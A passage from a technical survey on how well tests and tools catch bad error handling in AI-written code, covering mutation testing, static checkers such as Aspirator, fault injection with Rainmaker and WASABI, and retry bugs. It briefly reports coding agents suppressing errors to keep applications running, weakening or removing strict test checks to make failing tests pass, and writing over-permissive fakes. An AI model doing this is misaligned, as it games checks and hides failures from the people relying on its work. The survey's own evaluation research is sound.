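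Hamidi and colleagues tried to improve the assertions by hiding the code from the model. They gave it the task description and an input known to trigger the fault, and asked it to write the expected result. Detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average and, in the best case, from 1% to 28.6%.

These gains are hard to interpret because they appear only in suites selected by mutation score. Detection did not change in suites selected for coverage. Hamidi and colleagues attribute this to unchanged inputs, but the inputs were also unchanged in the suites that improved.

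The low detection rates apply to unusually difficult faults. The researchers dropped any fault that at least a quarter of their tests could trigger, then kept only the hardest remaining one for each task and model, which left 6,066. About 59% of the faulty programs they collected were too easy to include. They got some of the faulty code by giving models deliberately vague or incomplete descriptions. They did not break down the results by type of fault, so the results don't show whether failure paths are harder to test than other behaviour.

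### Mutants and models' own mistakes

A mutation score is useful only if tests that kill mutants also catch real faults. Earlier research on human-written code found that they tend to, but Hamidi and colleagues suggest that this may not be true of faults made by models. For each faulty program, they drew tests at random from a large pool and kept those that raised the mutation score, until the suite scored as high as the whole pool. They built suites for line and branch coverage in the same way. The suites chosen by mutation score triggered 32.2% of the faults, compared with 32.9% for line coverage and 38.9% for branch coverage.

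This evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing ways of choosing tests from one pool, not from matching individual mutants with individual faults. The tasks were also general-purpose, whereas mutation operators for error handling imitate mistakes that have caused real outages. One such operator swallows an error, as the HBase handler did when a region split failed. Nobody seems to have checked whether models make these mistakes, or how often. An evaluator could do so by collecting faulty handlers from model-written code and comparing them with the mutants.

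The experiment exposes a risk in using mutation on unchecked code, because a model can write both a faulty program and tests that get an excellent mutation score. The score measures how well the tests detect changes to the program's current behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is right. If a model leaves out the refund and writes a test that expects Anna to have paid, the test will kill mutants that change this result, and the score will rise.

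One remedy is to mutate a trusted reference solution instead of the model's code. For `place_order`, the reference would handle declined cards, lost replies, failed database writes and mail errors. Deleting one handler at a time produces mutants with omissions a model might make. Once the tests kill every mutant, the evaluator can run those tests on the model's solution, even if it has no handlers. The tests should still accept any reasonable response to each failure, not only the reference's.

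## Finding bad error handlers without running the code

A static checker reads code, in source or compiled form, and searches for patterns that usually indicate a problem. Unlike coverage and mutation testing, which evaluate a project's tests, it doesn't need a program that runs. It also needs no tests, fake services or injected faults, so it is the easiest way to inspect the error handlers that a model has written.

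### Aspirator's three rules

Aspirator is the checker that Yuan and colleagues built from the simplest mistakes in their study of production failures. It goes through a compiled Java program one instruction at a time. If an instruction can throw an exception, Aspirator finds the `catch` block that would receive it and issues a warning in three cases:

- The block is empty or only writes a log message.
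- The block contains a "TODO" or "FIXME" comment.
- The block catches a general type, such as `Exception`, that may cover several specific ones, and then shuts the program down.

An empty handler isn't always a mistake. In this Python example, the code after the handler deals with the error:

```python
address = None
try:
    address = parse_address(text)
except ValueError:
    pass
if address is None:
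    return "invalid address"
```

Aspirator therefore ignores an empty handler if the `try` block sets a variable that the next piece of code checks. It also ignores one if the `try` block ends by leaving the function or loop and more code follows the handler, because that code runs only after an exception. Yuan and colleagues also configured it to skip "file not found" exceptions, which rarely signalled a real problem, and exceptions from methods that close or clean up. These two settings removed many false alarms without hiding any of the simple mistakes in their failure study.

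They then ran Aspirator on nine widely used systems, including HDFS, HBase and the Tomcat web server, which together had 36,745 handlers. Checking each system took less than 15 seconds on a laptop. They called a warning a bug only if they could show that the handler might lead to a failure. If they could not work out the consequences, they called it a bad practice.

| Rule | New bugs | Bad practices |
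|---|---|---|
| Ignores the error or only logs it | 101 | 354 |
| Catches too much and shuts down | 4 | 14 |
| Contains "TODO" or "FIXME" | 16 | 11 |
| Total | 121 | 379 |

Another 115 warnings, 19% of the total, were false positives. Most came from handlers like the one above, except that the later check was in another function, where Aspirator doesn't look for it.

Most of the nine systems already used FindBugs, a checker with more than 400 rules, yet Aspirator found new bugs in all of them. In HBase, a handler only logged a message when the program failed to release a lock on a table, which could leave every server that needed the table waiting forever. In HDFS, an empty handler ignored errors while the system was recovering users' data, so some of the data could disappear silently.

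Yuan and colleagues reported 171 of the findings to developers, who fixed 73, confirmed another 70 and rejected 17. Some developers were unconvinced, and one wrote, "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception". Others had left comments explaining why a handler was empty. An HBase developer wrote that the exception would never happen, but a large enough number could cause it, and ignoring it could have lost data. Aspirator's own code contained five empty handlers, added only to make the program compile.

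Aspirator could have prevented 33% of the catastrophic failures in the original study's four Java systems, or about 13 of 40, if developers had fixed what it found. Its rules don't cover the causes of the other two-thirds. The share would probably be smaller for new code, because Yuan and colleagues derived the rules from those same failures.

### Four handlers a model might write

The snippets below show four ways that model-written code for the online shop could mishandle an error.

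```python
# Empty handler
try:
    db.save_order(order_id, customer.id, amount, charge.id)
except DatabaseError:
    pass

# Log-only handler
try:
    payments.refund(charge.id)
except PaymentError:
    log.error("refund failed")

# Broad catch
try:
    charge = payments.charge(customer.card, amount, key=order_id)
except Exception:
    return "declined"

# Made-up default
try:
    rate = rates.get("EUR", "USD")
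except NetworkError:
    rate = 1.0
```

A Python version of Aspirator's first rule would flag the empty handler and the log-only handler. In both cases, the customer has paid and nothing in the program will fix the failure.

The broad catch displays a message that the bank declined the card, whatever went wrong. If the processor's reply was lost, the customer may already have paid. This handler doesn't shut anything down, so Aspirator's rule for broad catches would miss it. Pylint, the Python checker, has a rule that flags broad catches in general, but some of those are harmless. For example, the outermost handler in a web server has to catch everything so that it can return an error page.

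The made-up default is the hardest to find. Its handler catches one specific exception and gives the program a value to continue with, as a good recovery would. But if the handler sets the exchange rate to 1.0, the shop converts €40 to $40. A handler that sets `recommendations = []` when the recommendation service is down has the same form, but it only leaves part of a page blank. Flagging every assignment in a handler would report both, while allowing such assignments would miss the wrong price.

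A reviewer has to know what the fallback value means and whether later code can distinguish it from a real one. Yesterday's exchange rate might be acceptable for displaying an estimate but not for taking a payment. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, describes a journal app in which an agent used a placeholder instead of a real access key for an AI service. When the user asked for a summary of an entry, the call failed and the app displayed a stock sentence beginning "Today was a good day". A pattern rule can't detect that this text isn't a summary.

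*AIRA* goes further than Aspirator with 15 checks, 13 of them automatic. One looks for code that returns a success message after an important operation fails. Another looks for functions that return `None` both when a search finds nothing and when the search fails. These checks catch some invented results, but only where the code fits a known pattern.

Using a language model as the reviewer may not solve the problem. In an experiment reported in *AIRA*, the MiniMax-M2 model applied the same checks to three files. It reported only five of the 22 failed checks that the automatic scanner had recorded. *AIRA* interprets this as the model overlooking concealed failures, but nobody established whether the model or the scanner was right, so some of the other 17 could be false alarms.

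### What a warning count leaves out

Suppose a model has written 500 handlers, of which 50 are harmful. A rule flags 30 of the harmful ones and 45 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Harmless | 45 | 405 | 450 |
| Total | 75 | 425 | 500 |

Precision is the share of warnings that are right, and recall is the share of harmful handlers that the rule finds:

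$$\text{precision} = \frac{30}{75} = 40\% \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{30}{50} = 60\%$$

A reviewer who reads only the 75 flagged handlers does 15% of the work of reading all 500 and finds 30 of the 50 harmful ones. The other 20 are among the 425 that the rule did not flag. The evaluator can estimate how many harmful handlers the rule missed by reading a random sample of the unflagged ones. In a sample of 100, about five would be harmful.

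Precision also depends on what share of the handlers are harmful. Suppose a better model writes 500 handlers, only 10 of them harmful, and the rule still catches 60% of harmful handlers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. The rule now produces 6 correct warnings and 49 false ones, a precision of 11%. Harmful handlers have fallen from 50 to 10, but warnings have fallen only from 75 to 55, so comparing the two models by their number of warnings would hide most of the improvement.

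Aspirator's precision is uncertain because it depends on how many of the 379 bad practices it flagged were real problems. It ranges from 20% if none were to 81% if all were. Developers accepted 58 of the 87 bad practices that Yuan and colleagues reported to them, which suggests that the true figure is closer to 81%, at least if a real problem is one that developers consider worth fixing.

Warnings from general-purpose checkers need a similar review. Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, had the AI code editor Cursor generate ten large applications and checked them with SonarQube, a commercial tool that covers many kinds of defect. They removed 1,612 false positives by hand, apparently about a third of the original warnings, and were left with 3,193 issues.

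### Static checks of AI-written code

Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025), in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, ran SonarQube on five models' solutions to 4,442 Java tasks. The researchers work for Sonar, which makes the tool. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and a small open model, OpenCoder-8B. For several of the models, one of the most common warnings was about generic exceptions, as in `throw new Exception()`. This warning concerns how code raises an error, which affects how its callers can handle it. If a payment library raises the same generic exception for a declined card and a lost connection, its callers can hardly avoid a broad catch.

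Mistakes in exception handling made up 12–17% of the bugs that SonarQube found in each model's code. The rate per line was low, at about 70 bugs in 371,000 lines for Claude Sonnet 4. The study had no human code for comparison, so the results can't show whether programmers would have done better.

Sabra and colleagues also report that models with higher test scores did not write cleaner code, but this depends on the measure. Claude Sonnet 4 passed the most tests (77%) and had 2.11 issues per passed task, against 1.45 for OpenCoder-8B, which passed the fewest (60%). But Claude Sonnet 4 had fewer issues per thousand lines of code, 19 against 32 for OpenCoder-8B. The figures per passed task also appear to include issues in solutions that failed their tests.

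In a 2025 comparison, Li and colleagues used an index to rate the robustness of model-written Java code against the human original. They judged 43.1% of the model-written code less robust, 42.9% equally robust and 14.1% more robust. The four models, released in January and September 2024, had between 1.3 and 7 billion parameters, which was small even then. The share judged less robust was 52.3% for the smallest model and 33.9% for the larger of the two Qwen models.

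This comparison contains little evidence about error handlers, because only about 3% of the programs had a `try` block, whether a person or a model wrote them. Over 90% of the weaknesses were missing conditions, most often a null check on an input. Such checks matter, but writing them takes a different skill from deciding what to do after a payment fails.

#### A study that favours the models

*Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. The study used SonarQube to compare solutions to Python programming puzzles by humans and by an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The human code accounted for 83–95% of the bugs at each level of difficulty.

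These percentages are each group's share of all the bugs found, not the rate of bugs in its code, so a group that supplied more code would tend to have a larger share. The puzzle collection includes several human solutions for each problem, which may have inflated the human share. Fewer warnings also didn't mean the programs worked. In a sample of 15 problems, all the human solutions passed their tests, compared with 53% of GPT-4o's answers to a plain prompt.

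Like the HumanEval problems, the puzzles have almost no failure path. Neither this result nor the 43.1% shows whether models are worse at error handling. One study counted general coding defects in puzzles, and the other counted conditions in short pieces of larger projects.

#### Code from real projects

*AIRA* makes the most direct comparison of handlers, matching 955 files from coding agents' merged pull requests with 955 human-written files of the same language and similar size. The exception-handling check recorded 263 failures in the agents' files and 185 in the human-written ones. Across all checks, the agents' files averaged 0.435 serious findings per file, compared with 0.242 for the human-written files.

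This is better evidence than the puzzles, but it has weaknesses. The scanner's author also ran the comparison, and the paper doesn't report how many findings were real defects. The scanner can count several findings in one file, so a few bad files can change the result. In an earlier, smaller comparison, one human file produced 22 of the 32 serious findings in human TypeScript code. The agents may also have written more handlers, which would give the scanner more to flag. The two groups were about equal on the checks for fallbacks and for unclear return values, so there is no sign that agents invent defaults more often than people do, but these are also the mistakes that a pattern rule is most likely to miss.

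Results vary between agents too. In another 2026 study, *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan searched pull requests for insecure patterns such as passwords written into the code. They appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Among agents, the share ranged from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code, whose pull requests were much larger. Kraishan didn't check error handlers, but the range suggests that an average for "AI-written code" depends heavily on which agents are sampled. Both studies took their agent code from AIDev, and the pull requests Kraishan used date from December 2024 to July 2025.

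DAPLab tested somewhat newer tools by building more than 15 applications with five of them, including Claude and Cursor. The tests ran up to November 2025, and two of the tools used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers sorted hundreds of failures into nine groups:

- layouts that did not match the request
- lost or inconsistent application state
- wrong business rules
- database mistakes
- faulty calls to outside services
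- security holes
- repeated code
- losing track of a large codebase
- poor error handling

DAPLab found that agents repeatedly suppressed errors to keep an application running. In one case, a failed request left the user looking at "Generating…" indefinitely, while the error message went to a developer console that the user had no reason to open. DAPLab gives no rates and tested no human programmers, so its review doesn't show how common the problem is.

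Other work from 2026 suggests the same but doesn't settle the comparison. Exception handling was among the most common problem areas in the ten applications that Kashif and colleagues generated, even though the applications averaged 91% when people tested their features. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran static checkers before and after each of 302,600 commits by AI tools, using data up to March 2026. Of the issues they could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. That figure covers every kind of issue, not just error handling, but it suggests developers leave many warnings unfixed.

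No study seems to have compared error handlers written by models released in 2026 with those written by human programmers for the same tasks. A careful study would have people judge a random sample from both groups, including handlers that no rule had flagged, without knowing who wrote them.

### Tools that write or repair handlers

Some tools try to add missing error handling automatically. Li and colleagues built one called RobGen, which works partly by making a model more likely to write `if` where it was already among the model's top three predictions. For the smaller Qwen model, this part of RobGen raised the average number of conditions per program from 1.97 to 5.40, while the human code averaged about 2. The share of programs that passed their tests fell slightly, from 39.1% to 37.0%.

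CatchAll, which Tao, Gu and colleagues (2026) introduce in *CATCHALL*, writes complete `catch` blocks for Java code. The right handler often depends on code in other files, since an exception can start several function calls away from the place that has to deal with it. CatchAll gives the model this context in five steps:

1. It collects `try` and `catch` blocks from many projects and records which exceptions developers caught around each library function.
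2. It follows the function calls connected with the new code through the rest of the project.
3. It asks a language model to choose the likely exception from the recorded candidates.
4. It finds 20 similar handlers in other projects and has the model turn them into a general pattern.
5. It has the model adapt the pattern to the new code.

To check whether the generated handlers worked, Tao and colleagues put 100 of them into four Android apps and ran unit tests that triggered the exceptions. They also compared 1,000 generated handlers with the developers' own. One measure, intent accuracy, is the number of kinds of action that both handlers take, such as logging, retrying or returning, divided by the number that appear in either. A handler that only logs scores 50% if the developer's handler logs and retries.

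| Measure, using GPT-4o | Plain prompt | Best competing tool | CatchAll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handlers that pass their tests | 13% | 25% | 29% |
| Intent accuracy | 46.8% | 48.0% | 60.1% |
| Exact exception type | 39.2% | 41.1% | 53.6% |

Context from the project clearly helped, since a plain prompt produced fewer than half as many working handlers. The record of which functions raise which exceptions mattered most. Without it, only 9% of the handlers passed. But 71% of CatchAll's handlers still failed, and its lead over the best competing tool was only four handlers out of 100, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might do much better with the same information.

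Comparing generated handlers with developers' handlers can also reward bad error handling. If a developer only logged an error, a generated handler that does the same gets the full score for intent, although Aspirator would flag both. CatchAll can also copy bad practices from the handlers it retrieves. The example pattern in its prompt logs the exception and then assigns a "default fallback" to the missing variable, the same way the shop ended up with an exchange rate of 1.0.

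## Making outside calls fail while the code runs

Fault injection makes an outside call fail while the program runs, to test how the code handles the error. For example, a test can make the exchange-rate service fail and then check what the customer paid. The result shows whether a fallback rate of 1.0 did harm, which a pattern rule can't determine. Fault injection also reveals missing error handlers.

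### Intercepting a call

The tester first lists the program's calls to networks, files and databases, including those inside error handlers. Each test then makes one call fail in a chosen way, lets the program continue, and checks both the return value or exception and the state left behind, such as payments taken and orders saved.

In a small program, a fake object can intercept the call. This one makes the first charge in `place_order` fail:

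```python
class FaultyPayments(FakePayments):
    def __init__(self, fault):
        super().__init__()
        self.fault = fault

    def charge(self, card, amount, key):
        fault, self.fault = self.fault, None   # fail only once
        if fault == "refused":
            raise CardDeclined()
        if fault == "timeout before":
            raise TimeoutError()
        charge = super().charge(card, amount, key)   # takes the money
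        if fault == "timeout after":
            raise TimeoutError()
        if fault == "malformed":
            return object()   # a reply with no id
        return charge
```

The test runs once per fault and accepts either a paid order or no payment and no order:

```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("fault",
    ["refused", "timeout before", "timeout after", "malformed"])
def test_charge_fault(fault):
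    payments, db, mailer = FaultyPayments(fault), FakeDatabase(), FakeMailer()
    try:
        result = place_order(ANNA, 40, "A17", payments, db, mailer)
    except Exception as error:
        result = error
    paid = payments.total_charged(ANNA.card)
    orders = db.count_orders(ANNA.id)
    assert (paid, orders) in [(0, 0), (40, 1)]
    assert (result == "confirmed") == (orders == 1)
```

If a solution records uncertain payments and looks them up later, the test has to run that lookup before it checks the totals.

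Larger programs need a more general way to intercept calls. *Push-Button Reliability Testing for Cloud-Backed Applications with Rainmaker*, by Chen, Sun and colleagues, describes a tool that puts a proxy between an application and the cloud services it uses. Rainmaker simulates an unavailable service by blocking the request and returning an error code. It simulates a lost reply by letting the request through and delaying the response until the application times out. Because the proxy works on network traffic, it needs no changes to the application's source code and also intercepts retries that a library makes on its own.

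Researchers and companies developed these techniques for software written by people. Yuan and colleagues mention two early tools. LFI injects errors where a program calls its libraries, and the other tool, FATE and DESTINI, injects combinations of several errors. Chaos engineering, which developed at Netflix, causes failures in live systems. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019) explains that timeouts and fallbacks run less often than normal code, so engineers have less confidence in them. *FastFI* (2026) injects failures into microservices, which are small programs that call one another over a network, by making them return "service unavailable" errors.

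### Twelve runs of `place_order`

The fake above covers four faults: a refusal, a timeout before the call takes effect, a timeout after it takes effect, and a malformed reply. In measurements of public web services, *Benchmarking Web API Quality -- Revisited* (2019) found that up to nearly 90% of unavailabilities produced no response at all, so a test that injects error codes without timeouts would miss the most common case.

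The normal path of `place_order` makes three outside calls. Testing each call with four faults, one fault per run, takes 12 runs. The table shows how the version with three handlers behaves in each run, assuming that the database and mail libraries report timeouts as `DatabaseError` and `MailError`.

| Fault | Charging the card | Saving the order | Sending the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | Returns "declined", takes no money | Refunds and raises an exception | Keeps the order and reports the missing email |
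| Timed out before taking effect | Raises an exception, takes no money | Refunds and raises an exception | Keeps the order and reports the missing email |
| Timed out after taking effect | Anna has paid but has no order | Refunds Anna but leaves the order in the database | Sends the email but reports that it didn't |
| Malformed reply | Anna has paid but has no order | No effect, since the function ignores the reply | No effect, since the function ignores the reply |

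Three runs leave the shop's records wrong, and a fourth gives the caller false information. The database handler looked complete in the earlier tests, but it treats every `DatabaseError` as if the order wasn't saved. If the database saved the order but its reply was lost, the shop refunds Anna and then ships the goods. The handler should check whether the order exists before it refunds the payment.

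### Two timeouts that look the same

`place_order` gets the same `TimeoutError` whether or not the processor took the money, so it has to respond the same way in both cases. Giving up can leave a payment without an order, and charging again without a key can take 80 instead of 40. Code with either mistake can pass a test that includes only timeouts before the charge takes effect.

Retrying with the same idempotency key works in both cases. But `place_order` passes a key and never retries, so the key has no effect unless something else repeats the request.

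Retries can also happen inside a library, where the application's developers may not expect them. Chen and colleagues found an example in Microsoft's BotBuilder, which stores chat logs in a cloud service. The service created a log file, but its reply timed out, so the library tried to create the file again and got an "already exists" error. BotBuilder didn't handle that error, so it stopped uploading and lost the remaining logs. In another Microsoft project, Orleans, a function meant to remove one message from a queue could remove several, because each retry removed another. If the retries emptied the queue, the library returned an empty result that crashed the program.

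Rainmaker tests for these bugs with four patterns of faults:

- The first reply times out, and the retry goes through normally.
- Every reply times out, although the service may have carried out every request.
- Every request gets a "service unavailable" error and never reaches the service.
- The first reply times out, and every retry gets a "service unavailable" error.

In the last pattern, which is easy to overlook, the first request succeeds but the program ends up with an error that normally means nothing happened. For calls without retries, the four patterns reduce to two: an error before the call takes effect and a timeout after it.

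Chen and colleagues ran Rainmaker on 11 popular applications and found 73 new bugs. Developers confirmed 55 and fixed 51. The tool's false-positive rate was 1.96%.

### Starting from the system or from a handler

A tester can run the whole system, inject errors at various points and see what breaks. Yuan and colleagues call this top-down and recommend working bottom-up instead, by choosing an error handler and writing a test that reaches it.

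Their reason is that many failures need a rare sequence of events before the injected error can do harm. Of the failures they studied, 38% occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time. A top-down tester would have to search a huge number of sequences to reach the right state, while a bottom-up tester can set up that state directly. Running the error handler even once would have exposed many of the bugs behind catastrophic failures, so Yuan and colleagues expected better test coverage of handlers to help more than random fault injection.

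The evidence for this is somewhat one-sided. Hadoop's developers already used an error-injection framework, so before the study began they had probably fixed the bugs that top-down testing is good at finding. The result shows where to look next in a well-tested system, not in code that a model has just written.

A tester who starts from the handlers also misses calls that have none. In `place_order`, this approach would miss the lost charge because no `except` clause there catches a `TimeoutError`. For AI-written code, a tester can write a test for each handler and then inject faults into every call whose errors no handler catches.

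### How many combinations to run

With four faults for each of three calls, there are 48 ways to make two different calls fail (three pairs of calls times 16 pairs of faults). A program with 20 calls has 80 single-fault runs, 3,040 combinations of two faults and 72,960 combinations of three.

Yuan and colleagues' count of the events behind each production failure might seem to demand such combinations:

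| Events needed | Share of the 198 failures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 5% |
| More than 4 | 5% |

Of the failures, 77% needed more than one event, and 90% needed no more than three. But most of these events were not faults. They included ordinary actions such as starting a service or writing to a file. The order of events also mattered in 88% of the failures that needed more than one event. The figures therefore support combining one fault with realistic normal use more than they support injecting two faults at once.

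`place_order` has a bug that shows the difference. Suppose the database fails to save order A17. The handler refunds Anna, and she tries again a minute later with the same order number. If the processor responds to a repeated key with the stored result of the first request, it returns the old charge, which the shop has already refunded. The function then saves the order and returns "confirmed", but Anna has paid nothing. The bug takes two ordinary requests and one fault to appear, so none of the 12 runs would reveal it unless the test placed the order again afterwards. One fix is to use a new key for each attempt after a refund, while keeping the same key for retries of a single charge.

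Most of the 48 two-fault combinations aren't worth testing. A fault in the charge usually stops the function before it reaches the database, so the second fault never occurs. Only four of the 48 make both calls fail. If the function retried timed-out charges, that number would rise to 20.

The 48 runs also leave out an important combination, a database fault followed by a failed refund. The refund is a fourth outside call, which the database handler makes after three of the database faults. It can fail in the same four ways, which adds 12 runs. For example, if the processor refuses the refund, Anna has paid and has no order.

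It is reasonable to test `place_order` with the 12 single faults and the 12 refund faults, repeating the order after each. Further combinations can wait until retries in the code make them reachable. Rainmaker's results support starting this way, since each of its tests injects faults into only one call and that call's retries. But Yuan and colleagues studied large distributed systems, so their percentages are only a rough guide for a single function.

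### Retry bugs

A function that retries a timed-out charge could look like this:

```python
def charge_with_retry(payments, card, amount, order_id):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return payments.charge(card, amount, key=order_id)
        except TimeoutError:
            if attempt == 2:
                raise
            time.sleep(2 ** attempt)
```

The code retries only timeouts. It makes at most three attempts, all with the same key, and waits longer after the second failure than after the first. If the third attempt also times out, the payment may or may not have gone through, so the caller still has to look it up later.

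Developers get each of these choices wrong. *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?* (Stoica, Sethi and colleagues, 2024) examines 70 retry bugs from widely used Java systems, including HBase, Kafka and Elasticsearch.

| What was wrong | Bugs |
|---|---|
| The program retried the wrong errors or didn't retry the right ones | 17 |
| Retrying was missing or switched off | 8 |
| There was no delay between attempts | 10 |
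| The limit on attempts was missing or wrong | 13 |
| The program didn't clean up before trying again | 12 |
| The program lost track of which job it was retrying | 8 |
| Other faults in carrying out the retry | 2 |

The first four rows cover bugs caused by bad policies about whether and when to retry, and they account for 48 of the bugs (69%). The other 22 (31%) come from broken mechanisms, where retrying was reasonable but the program retried incorrectly.

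Retry policies are hard to maintain because the list of errors keeps changing. After an upgrade, a library that HBase depends on began returning a new temporary error, and for over a year HBase didn't retry it. Hadoop, by contrast, retried permission errors when it was supposed to give up, because some code wrapped them in a more general exception that Hadoop always retried.

One broken mechanism was in HBase, which had to create a set of files after emptying a table. If it failed partway through, it retried without deleting the files it had already written, and those files made every later attempt fail.

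Existing tests rarely catch such bugs. Only 0.1–0.5% of the systems' tests concerned retries, and most of those just checked that the program caught the exception.

#### How WASABI finds retry code

Stoica and colleagues built WASABI, a tool that reuses a project's existing tests to look for retry bugs. It first has to find the retry code, which is difficult because 45% of the bugs they studied were in code that retried through a queue or a series of stored states instead of a simple loop.

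WASABI searches for retry code in two ways. A conventional program analysis looks for loops that can start again after an exception and that contain a name such as "retry". Without the name filter, it would have reported 725 loops instead of 205, and most of the extra ones were apparently unrelated to retries. GPT-4 also checks each source file for retry code. Together, the two methods found 323 pieces of retry code in eight systems. GPT-4 found all 84 that were not loops but missed about 100 loops, mostly in long files. A current model would probably miss fewer.

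#### How WASABI tests it

WASABI then runs existing tests that reach the retry code and throws an exception just before the call that the program would retry. It does this once in one run, to check whether the program works properly after a retry, and up to 100 times in another, to check whether the program ever waits between retries or stops retrying.

The project's own assertions might not detect a retry bug, so WASABI adds three rules. It reports a missing limit if the program retries 100 times or the test runs for over 15 minutes, a missing delay if there is no pause between attempts, and a possibly broken retry mechanism if the test ends with an exception other than the injected one. In one HDFS test, a single network exception caused a crash because the handler tried to log details of an object that the program hadn't created yet.

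To save time, WASABI tests each piece of retry code in as few tests as possible, which cut the number of runs by a factor of 27 to 170. Most systems still took about ten hours to test.

WASABI also looks for bugs without running the code. GPT-4 answers questions about retry delays and limits, and the program analysis looks for exceptions that a system retries in most places but not all, or in only a few.

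| Method | Reports | Real bugs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests with injected exceptions | 63 | 42 | 21 |
| GPT-4 reading the code | 139 | 79 | 60 |
| Program analysis of inconsistent retries | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| All three, without duplicates | 191 | 109 | 82 |

The tests and GPT-4 found only 20 bugs in common, so the two methods complement each other well. Stoica and colleagues themselves judged which reports were real bugs.

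In eight false alarms from the tests, the program retried without a pause but changed something small each time, such as which server it contacted, so it may not have needed a delay. In eight others, the test called the code many times for separate tasks, so the code appeared to retry forever. GPT-4's most common mistake was to identify ordinary code as retry code.

Of the 42 bugs that the tests found, 37 were missing limits or delays and only five were broken mechanisms. One reason may be that WASABI throws its exception before the call runs, so it never simulates a call that takes effect but whose reply is lost. It would therefore miss a second charge that lacks an idempotency key. The existing tests also reached only 135 of the 323 pieces of retry code, partly because WASABI can't inject errors that a program reports through return codes.

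### Fixed fault lists and faults written by a model

The four faults for `place_order` form a fixed list. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a longer list for agents' tool calls and gives each fault a probability, such as 30% for timeouts, 25% for server errors and 2% for empty responses. A fixed list makes results easy to compare and repeat, but it includes only the faults its designers thought of. The paper's list has a single entry for timeouts, so it doesn't separate timed-out calls that took effect from those that didn't.

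A language model can suggest faults that suit a particular call. *MockMaster* (2026) gives a model the specification of a call and its arguments and asks it for every error the service might return. For a payment, the model might suggest an expired card or a charge that the bank is still reviewing.

The most direct comparison of the two approaches injects defects into source code rather than errors into calls. In *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) tested OpenStack, software for running a cloud platform. They generated some defects with ProFIPy, a tool that applies fixed rules such as removing a function call, and others with two models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, which they had trained further on about 5,000 real Python bugs. In each of the 122 runs, they changed one function, then started a virtual machine, attached a storage volume, and wrote and read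 data.

On the 37 functions that all three altered, the number of visible failures was similar: 19 for ProFIPy, 18 for DeepSeek-Coder and 22 for Qwen2.5-Coder. The kinds of failure differed, especially in Nova, the part of OpenStack that runs virtual machines.

| Outcome on the 20 shared Nova functions | ProFIPy | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service crashed while starting | 1 | 6 | 5 |
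| The operation reported success but left something unusable | 7 | 2 | 4 |

De Rosa and colleagues suggest that the models rewrote larger parts of a function, which often stopped the service at once. ProFIPy's smaller changes let the program continue, so errors had time to spread. But the models also produced defects that no fixed rule covered. One of Qwen's defects made OpenStack report a volume as attached when it was unusable, and only the test that wrote and read data revealed the problem.

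These counts are small and come from one workload on one old version of OpenStack, so they don't show that either approach is better. They also can't show whether models write realistic call errors, because nobody injected any. De Rosa and colleagues recommend using models to discover new faults, then turning the useful ones into fixed rules. This would suit call errors too, because fixed rules would test every solution against the same faults.

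### False alarms

A correct program can fail a fault-injection test if the injected fault could never happen in reality. Chen and colleagues give the example of a service that completes a write and then returns "service unavailable", which would contradict the service's own rules. Code that retries after this error would look wrong, although the mistake is in the test. For the same reason, a fake card processor should never take the money and then report that the bank declined the card.

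An exception that escapes from the program isn't necessarily a bug either, since a function may correctly leave an error to its caller. This accounted for about 90% of the crashes in WASABI's tests. Rainmaker and WASABI filter out crashes whose final exception matches the injected one. In one application, Rainmaker injected "service unavailable" while the program was creating a storage container. The program swallowed that error and later failed with "container does not exist", and the mismatch correctly indicated a bug. But the filter would also hide a payment that timed out without leaving an order, because the final exception is the injected one, so a test has to check the state as well.

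#### Flaky runs

It is better to specify exactly which call fails than to inject faults at random, because random faults can make a test flaky, so that it passes once and fails the next time on the same code. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) lists timing, randomness and test order among the causes of flakiness. *I-PTC* (2026) specifies which calls fail in its tests of agents, for example by making the first request for a payment history fail and the second succeed.

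AI-written code can be flaky in its own ways. Mahmud and colleagues found solutions that built "unique" keys from the current time. Two runs within the same second produced the same key, so the code looked safe, but a run one second later produced a different key. Other solutions shared temporary file names. The researchers fixed the simulated time, gave every run its own folder and fixed the order in which Python stores certain data. When they repeated the whole experiment, all 202,401 outcomes were identical.

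#### Fakes that differ from the real service

A fake that behaves differently from the real service can make correct code fail a test or faulty code pass. If the fake card processor ignores idempotency keys, it charges Anna twice even when the code retries correctly. If it treats any two charges of the same amount as one, the test can pass even when the code omits the key.

It can be hard to find out how a real service reports errors. Chen and colleagues found that some error codes were missing from Azure's documentation, and that a missing queue produced code 404 on Azure but 400 on Amazon's service. Different versions of the same library also retried different errors. A tester should therefore compare the fake service's replies with those of the real service, or of its official test version, before relying on the test results.

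A model may also write fakes that are too permissive. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) found that models sometimes replaced several responses, each meant for a different input, with one that accepted any input. Agents often repaired failing tests by weakening or removing strict checks. A fake processor written this way might approve every card, including the one the test needs it to decline.

### What researchers have tested in AI-written code

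Few experiments have injected failing calls into code that a model wrote. The closest is by Mahmud and colleagues, who tested 9,100 solutions from ten models on 24 backend tasks. Besides killing each program, they ran it with errors that its handlers could catch. They intercepted each database statement, file change and email, and raised the error that the call would raise if it failed. For calls in loops, they did this on the first, middle and last repetition. They then ran the program again and inspected the data.

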